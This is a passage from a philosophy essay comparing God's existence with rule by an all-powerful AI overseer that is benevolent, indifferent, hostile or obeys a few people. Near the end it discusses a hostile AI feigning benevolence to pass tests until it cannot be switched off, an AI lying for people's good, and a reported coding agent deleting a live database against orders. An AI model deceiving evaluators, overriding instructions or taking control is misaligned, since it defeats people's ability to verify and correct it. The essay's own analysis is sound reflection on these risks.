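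Azadegan uses "gratuitous evil" to mean evil for which we can see no good reason. If such evil lets people plead and rebel, it has a purpose and isn't gratuitous in the usual sense. His answer to the anti-theist is also weak because Sartre and Nietzsche were atheists. They could have rebelled just as well against a God who didn't exist, so their rebellion gives nobody a reason to want God to exist.

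Ballard (2024), in *The Threat of Anti-Theism*, also argues that anti-theism threatens belief in God, but he bases his argument on the Bible rather than on the idea that God would compensate people for their losses. He points out that, according to the Bible, God's existence is a great good that everyone should greet with joyful devotion. If God's existence were bad for us, such devotion would be out of place, and the theism of most practising believers would be false. This is a serious problem for a believer who thinks God makes our lives worse overall, but less of a problem for one who admits a single drawback, since a bride can be joyful on her wedding day and still know she will miss living alone.

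Kahane denies that God's goodness rules out anti-theism. If God allows no gratuitous evil, he has a good enough reason for every bad thing he allows, but that reason concerns only the choices open to him. He can't create people without knowing their thoughts, so he has to choose between people without privacy and no people. Kahane thinks creating people is easily worth the loss of privacy, so the loss is justified. But it doesn't follow that God makes up for the loss when his universe is compared with one where people exist without him.

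Suppose any child a couple had would get hay fever. They have a good reason to have a child anyway, and nobody would accuse them of allowing a pointless evil. But their son would still be better off if hay fever didn't run in the family, and his parents' good reason for having him doesn't alone make up for his hay fever.

A theist might answer that an all-powerful God could easily give people enough to make up for their lost privacy, and that a loving God would want to. If so, we have good reason to expect that God's existence would leave nobody worse off overall. But people would still have lost something, since otherwise God would have nothing to make up for. Tooley and Schellenberg therefore need to show that privacy and independence from God have no value, and they can't do that by appealing to God's goodness.

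A benevolent AI offers less assurance than a perfectly good God that losses will be made up for. If someone suffered a loss that such a God would have made up for and nobody ever did, that would be evidence against God's existence but not against the AI's. The AI might be unable to make up for the loss, for example because the person had died, or it might have misjudged what she needed or decided that other people's interests mattered more. Similarly, a well-meaning government may flood a village to build a reservoir, and the villagers may never get back anything as good as what they lost.

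An AI whose values differed from ours might also be mistaken about what is good, and nobody could overrule it. The encyclopedia mentions the worry that what we consider good might be bad according to God, but in that case we would presumably be the ones who were wrong.

Unlike God, though, an AI could shut itself down for our sake. Kahane considers the idea that God might end his own existence for us, but points out how far this is from ordinary theism. An AI that cared about people and realised they would be better off without it would have a good reason to shut down. However, it might judge this wrongly, or stay because most people were better off with it, even if some were much worse off.

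### One person's ledger

A retired postman wonders whether God's existence would be better for him than the universe as naturalists describe it. He gives each loss and gain an invented score. He scores the loss of privacy at −8, the loss of independence at −10, and the loss of significance in his own efforts at −6. Protection from lasting harm gets +20 and final justice +10. The total is +6, so he is a narrow anti-theist about privacy, independence and effort, but a wide pro-theist because he judges that God's existence would be better for him overall.

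He then does the same for a benevolent AI, comparing it with a future in which people govern themselves. He starts with the same scores except for final justice, which the AI can't supply.

| | God | AI without justice | AI with some justice | Discreet AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | −8 | −8 | −8 | −3 |
| Independence | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Effort | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Protection | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
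| Justice | +10 | 0 | +4 | +1 |
| Total | +6 | −4 | 0 | +2 |

Without justice, the total falls to −4, so the postman would be better off without the AI. If he thinks justice for the living is worth 4, his total is zero. The last column is for an AI that stays out of people's homes. He keeps more of his privacy, but the AI finds out about fewer crimes, so he gets less justice. His total is slightly positive if the AI can protect him equally well without looking into his home. If his protection dropped by more than 2 points, his total would be negative again.

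Lougheed's point about justice applies to the whole table, because the gains and losses depend on the same abilities. An AI that can stop any dictator can also overrule the postman, and if it can cure everybody, nobody needs the doctor. The postman therefore can't keep the +20 for protection and drop the −10 for independence. His other scores may also differ between God and the AI. His efforts may lose more significance under an AI that does people's work for them than under a God who mostly leaves it to them. If he raised that loss from 6 to 9, the discreet AI's total would fall from +2 to −1.

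Some scores also overlap. An AI that prevented nearly every crime would leave few victims to compensate, so the postman might not much miss final justice for himself, though he might still want it for his grandfather, who died in a prison camp.

The numbers are invented and close together, so whether a total comes out positive or negative doesn't mean much. But writing the scores down makes it easier to see what people disagree about. If the postman's sister scores final justice at 2, her total for God is −2, so she could agree with her brother about everything the overseer would take away and still be a wide anti-theist.

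### When one loss destroys a life's work

So far, the postman has treated independence as one good among several. Suppose instead that he has spent every evening for forty years campaigning for his island to govern itself, and sees this as the purpose of his life. If a discreet AI took over, it would permanently end that project. His total would still be +2, but it would be strange to tell him that he is therefore better off.

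He could change the score for independence from −10 to −40, which would bring the total down to −28. But he can't measure whether the loss should count as 40 rather than 10 or 25. He would choose a number that large only because he had already decided that the AI's protection couldn't make up for the end of his campaign, so the total wouldn't give him a reason for that decision.

The other scores may change as well. Protection is worth 20 to someone who has things he wants to do with a longer, safer life. If the postman has lost the thing he most wanted to do, those extra years may be worth less to him, perhaps until he finds something else to care about. We can't simply add up the scores if one of them affects the others.

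Even if +2 were the right total, he might reasonably prefer that the AI not exist. Kahane compares such preferences with deontological rules, which forbid certain acts even when they would have the best results. He suggests that we can have reason to prefer a world where we don't suffer certain indignities, even if it isn't better for us overall. A father might refuse a larger house if accepting it meant never speaking to his daughter again, and he wouldn't need to weigh the extra space against the relationship.

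Kahane's argument about the best godless worlds needs only a modest version of this idea, in which such reasons decide between options that are about equally good. He thinks these reasons may extend much further, but he doesn't defend the stronger claim. They must have some limit. If the father's other children would freeze without the house, he might have to take it, and the postman could hardly keep preferring self-government if it meant that everybody on the island would die.

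Between those extremes, two people can agree on every score and still reasonably want different things. The postman's neighbour never cared who governed the island, and her son has a disease that only the AI could cure. She has good reason to hope for the AI, and the postman has good reason to hope against it. They can't both get what they want, because the AI would govern the whole island.

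## Overseers that are indifferent, hostile or run by a few people

The postman and his neighbour disagree about the AI, but both assume that it means well. Anti-theists likewise grant that God would be perfectly good, so it takes some argument to show that his existence would make our lives worse in any way. The case against a bad overseer is easier to make. But an overseer can fall short of goodness in several ways, and these don't all affect privacy, independence and effort alike.

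### The God of the philosophers and the gods of religions

In *Axiology*, Tooley distinguishes whether God's existence would be good from whether the existence of a particular religion's deity would be. Philosophers define God as perfectly good, whereas a religion's deity has whatever character its scriptures and teachers give him. Tooley calls the distinction trivial, but he thinks even the best discussions have suffered from overlooking it.

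According to Kraay, Tooley thinks people see drawbacks in God's existence because the major monotheisms have influenced their idea of God too much. He argues that reading a person's thoughts without her consent would probably be wrong, at least sometimes, and concludes that a perfectly good being probably wouldn't know everything. In *Does God Matter?*, a review of the book that contains Tooley's chapter, Crummett explains that this God would learn our thoughts only when he had an overriding reason. Tooley therefore has to deny that God is necessarily omniscient, which many theists won't accept.

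Tooley can do this because he is asking what a perfect being would be like. If a trait would make things worse, he can conclude that God lacks it. The same reasoning can't remove a trait from an AI. If an AI reads everyone's letters, it can keep doing so even if we refuse to call it benevolent.

Hitchens's "celestial North Korea" fits some of the gods of religion much better than Tooley's God. He objected partly to a ruler who keeps hold of people after they die, and many Christians and Muslims believe that God sends people to hell. Stowell (2025), in *Part 1* of a series on the subject, argues that if a perfect being exists, hell does not, because a perfect being couldn't send people there. Rooney, in *Moorean Reasons to Reject Three Objections to the Possibility of Damnation*, defends the traditional doctrine. On the classical picture of sin, he says, anyone who sins seriously chooses an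 eternal destiny apart from God, so the damned alone are responsible for their damnation.

If Rooney is right, God is less like a tyrant than like a host who lets his guests leave. But a guest who leaves can usually come back, and most people who do wrong don't know that they are choosing where to spend eternity. Few of us would say that a North Korean prisoner chose the prison camp, even if he broke a law on purpose.

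A doctrine of hell can also overturn a verdict that someone reached without it. The postman's total for God was +6. Suppose he now thinks he has a one in a thousand chance of going to hell, and scores each year there at −1. After 6,000 years his expected loss cancels the +6, and hell has no end. A believer who is nearly certain of heaven will also add an endless gain, which at those odds would be far larger than the expected loss from hell. Either way, the −8 for privacy hardly matters, and the postman mainly needs to know how likely heaven and hell are.

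Hitchens's remark that benign supervision would be worse also applies to the God of the philosophers, so it makes him an anti-theist in Kahane's sense as well as an opponent of religion.

### An AI that keeps people alive without caring about them

A factory owner might keep hens in cages while sparrows nest on his roof. He doesn't care about either, but he wants eggs, so he decides what the hens eat and how long they live. The sparrows do as they please until he replaces the roof.

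*Why the indifference of the universe is irrelevant to life's meaning* distinguishes two things people may mean when they call the universe indifferent, that it has no concern for us or that it has no preferences about what we do. For example, someone who owns hens may have no concern for them but strong preferences about what they do, and neither concern for the sparrows nearby nor preferences about what they do.

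Life under an indifferent AI would therefore depend on why it let people live. If it needed our labour, or had to follow an old rule that no human may die, we would be like the hens. An AI following that rule might confine everybody to a ward, since people who never go out have fewer accidents. If the AI merely had no reason to kill us, we would be more like the sparrows. That kind of AI is the more interesting one to compare with God.

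An indifferent AI might never look at your diary, so you might have more privacy than under a benevolent AI that wanted to understand you. But it would watch for threats to its machinery, and it would have no scruples about what it learned. Jill could say that a good God would never publish anyone's social security number. An indifferent AI wouldn't publish yours out of spite, but it might leave its records open to anyone, because it wouldn't mind if somebody blackmailed you. People would then want privacy mainly to be safe, whether or not it is also good in itself.

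The AI might also interfere less often than a benevolent one would, since it wouldn't stop anyone from drinking too much or marrying badly. But Luck defended domination only by an overseer who would interfere for the right reasons, and this AI would interfere when it was convenient. It might flood a valley to cool its computers without considering the villagers who live there.

Crummett's objection to Kahane fails here too. He worries that people who regret ranking below a truly superior being are only envious. The AI would be cleverer and stronger than the villagers, but a machine that drowns people for convenience isn't their moral superior, and resenting it wouldn't be envy.

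Human effort would matter more if the AI were indifferent. An AI that didn't care about the boy with the ruptured spleen wouldn't operate on him, so the doctor would be needed again. In *Is the Universe Indifferent?*, Kahane similarly thinks the universe leaves room for distinctive achievements by resisting what we try to do. But the doctor would have no reason to be grateful. Her work would matter because the AI let children die whom it could easily have saved, and she would lose her hospital if the AI ever wanted the land.

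Mulgan, in *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?*, describes a universe whose creator has a purpose that doesn't involve human beings. He thinks people could still find meaning in it. They would have an extra reason to study the universe, and they could admire or imitate God without expecting him to love them back. They could also give more weight to whatever resembled God's values. For example, if God made the universe because it contains complex things united by simple laws, people would have a new reason to prefer ordered, imaginative work to frivolous pleasures.

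Little of this would apply to an indifferent AI. Mulgan's God is morally perfect, so his purposes are worth caring about even if they don't include us. The AI's purpose might be to make as many paper clips as possible. People would study it to keep out of trouble, as sailors study the weather.

In one respect, though, the AI would be easier to live with than Mulgan's God. If a perfect being takes no interest in us, perhaps we aren't worth his interest. Kahane separates the worry that humans are insignificant from the worry that the universe is indifferent, because people who complain of indifference are finding fault with the universe, not themselves. People the AI ignored could likewise find fault with the AI, since its neglect would show only how someone had built it.

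### An AI that is hostile

If a hostile AI killed everybody, we would be back to comparing an overseer with extinction. A hostile AI that kept people alive would have some aim for them, perhaps to make them suffer or to defeat them. An indifferent AI would harm people who were in its way, but they could try to learn how to avoid it. A hostile one would be worse because it would seek them out.

Under a hostile AI, people would need privacy to survive, whether or not privacy is also good in itself. A family hiding from soldiers in an attic needs it for the same reason. The AI could use anything it knew about where you slept or whom you loved to hurt you, and if it knew nearly everything, nobody could hide. The abilities that made the benevolent AI useful would make this one terrible, since an AI that could reach every burning car in time to help could also set cars on fire.

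This master would interfere constantly, so even defenders of negative liberty would call its subjects unfree, without needing Pettit's account of freedom.

Under a hostile AI, helping one another would matter a great deal. If a mother gave her food to her child, nobody would make it up to her later, so Wielenberg would have to count this as a true sacrifice. Doctors would always be needed. But the AI could undo anything it noticed, and it might let people build a school for the pleasure of burning it down. People's efforts could therefore be futile, though comforting a frightened child is worth something even if the comfort lasts only an hour.

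The case of a hostile overseer also counts against giving much weight to the chance of true sacrifice. If that chance were very valuable, such an overseer would be good in one respect, because it would provide so many occasions for sacrifice, and hardly anybody would accept that.

### An AI that obeys a few people

If the AI instead has no aims of its own and does whatever a dozen people tell it to do, the ordinary case against human tyranny applies to those people. They rule others who never consented and can't remove them, and they are as likely as anyone to be greedy, frightened or wrong.

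The comparison with God adds little here because the dozen didn't create anyone and aren't perfectly good, so the usual grounds for God's authority don't apply to them. Crummett, who doubts that ranking below God is bad at all, thinks the relationship between master and slave is objectionable largely because human beings are moral equals. A theist can therefore accept God's authority but reject the dozen's, even if they are kind.

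The AI does make the tyranny harder to end. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the power his subjects lend him, so they can bring him down by refusing to serve. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and clerks can deliberately lose files, but an obedient AI would do neither. Tyrants also die, and their successors often quarrel, but the dozen people who control the AI could leave it to their children with its instructions intact.

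Secret police have always had more letters than they could read. An AI could read all of them and show the rulers only the ones they cared about. A woman who didn't mind a machine knowing her secrets could reasonably mind if a man who had once wanted to marry her learned them too.

People would also have good reason to pander, since flattery often works on vain men, though it might be wasted on a superintelligence. But a human ruler can feel ashamed or change his mind, and one of the dozen might turn against the others. The woman who campaigned for her country's independence would therefore have opponents she could hope to persuade, so her project would make more sense than it did under a benevolent AI.

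Whether effort mattered would depend on what the rulers wanted. If they reserved the AI's surgery for their friends, the boy's life would depend on the doctor again. Her work would be as important as before, but only because the rulers were treating him unjustly.

### Not knowing which kind it is

People living under an all-powerful AI might not know whether it cared about them, or whether somebody was giving it orders. We usually judge people's good will by how they behave when they could get away with behaving badly. An AI can't get away with much while people can still switch it off, so a hostile one that is clever enough to foresee the consequences will behave as well as a benevolent one.

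Suppose some engineers are 80 per cent sure their AI is benevolent and think a hostile one would have a 95 per cent chance of passing their tests. If the AI passes, they should be only about 81 per cent sure, because a hostile AI would have been nearly as likely to pass as a benevolent one.

Once nobody can switch the AI off, a hostile one has much less reason to pretend to be benevolent. Suppose a hostile AI would have a 90 per cent chance of revealing itself within ten years. People who began about 80 per cent sure that their AI was benevolent should then be about 98 per cent sure after ten good years. Good behaviour is therefore better evidence when the AI is free to do as it likes, and it can still be possible to verify that a powerful overseer is benevolent. But this evidence comes too late to help anyone decide whether to build the AI.

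These numbers are invented, and the second is probably too generous. A hostile AI with plans for a thousand years might be willing to act kindly for ten. An indifferent AI that followed a rule could look kind for a century, until a case came up that the rule didn't cover. It might also control the news, so people in one city might never hear what it had done in another.

Engineers could try to discover an AI's aims by examining its workings, which nobody can do with God. If this worked, they wouldn't have to rely on its behaviour, but they would need a reliable method before it became too powerful to correct. Nobody can yet guarantee good conduct even in much weaker systems. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database although he had told it not to change anything, and AI companies have since reported more serious cases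 of agents exceeding their authority.

Believers face a similar doubt about God. Mulgan thinks the best arguments for a creator, such as the argument that something must explain why the universe exists, show at most that some God exists. They give no evidence that he is kind. The suffering in the world is evidence only against a kind God, since a God who took no interest in us might well allow it. Mulgan thinks reasonable people can interpret the universe in several ways, and that we should be especially wary of the interpretations that flatter us.

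One answer is that God is good by definition. Maitzen, in *Normative Objections to Theism*, points out that every version of the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the idea of God, assumes that anything deserving the title "God" must be as great as possible. If the argument worked, it would prove God's goodness as well as his existence. Without the assumption, Maitzen says, God might be only finitely old and even perishable. People can't make an AI good by definition, and it could break down. If an AI ran a waterworks and nobody remembered how to run it, the AI's failure could be as dangerous as its hostility.

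Believers may also rely on what God has told them. Descartes held that God couldn't deceive anyone, though Maitzen disagrees. An AI's assurances would be much less reliable, because a hostile AI would also say it was benevolent. Even a benevolent AI might lie for people's own good, as doctors used to hide fatal diagnoses from patients. Crummett thinks such a lie may wrong a person even if it is best for her, but an AI devoted to our welfare might see nothing wrong with it.

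Many believers would say they trust God as a child trusts a parent, without first working out that he is good. Psychologists call a child's bond with her caregiver attachment. According to *Attachment to God Part 2* (2006), a post on the psychology and religion blog Experimental Theology, people use the person they are attached to as a base for exploring and a refuge when they are hurt. *Attachment to God Part 3* (2006), on the same blog, describes believers who fear that God will abandon them but also reject closeness to him, so they are frightened whether they approach him or pull away.

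People who doubted their AI could easily end up in the same position. A woman who finds a lump in her breast may know that the AI is the best doctor, but not whether it wants her to live. If she avoids it, she may die of something curable. If she consults it, she is trusting it with her life, and she can't be sure that it hasn't influenced any second opinion she gets.

Some plans would still make sense despite the doubt. A man of forty deciding whether to save for old age won't need the money if the AI is benevolent, and won't get to enjoy it if the AI is hostile. But he will need all of it if the AI is indifferent, so he should probably save. Deciding whether to have a child is harder, because either choice could be wrong. Under a benevolent AI the child would have a better life than almost anyone in history, and under a hostile one it might have been kinder not to have her.

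Kraay describes a suggestion by the philosopher Travis Dumsday that God may hide partly out of mercy, so that some people needn't know about a just punishment that awaits them. Similarly, if the AI is hostile and the man who is saving can do nothing about it, he may be happier not knowing. But if he had known, he might have spent the money on a trip to see his brother while they still had time.
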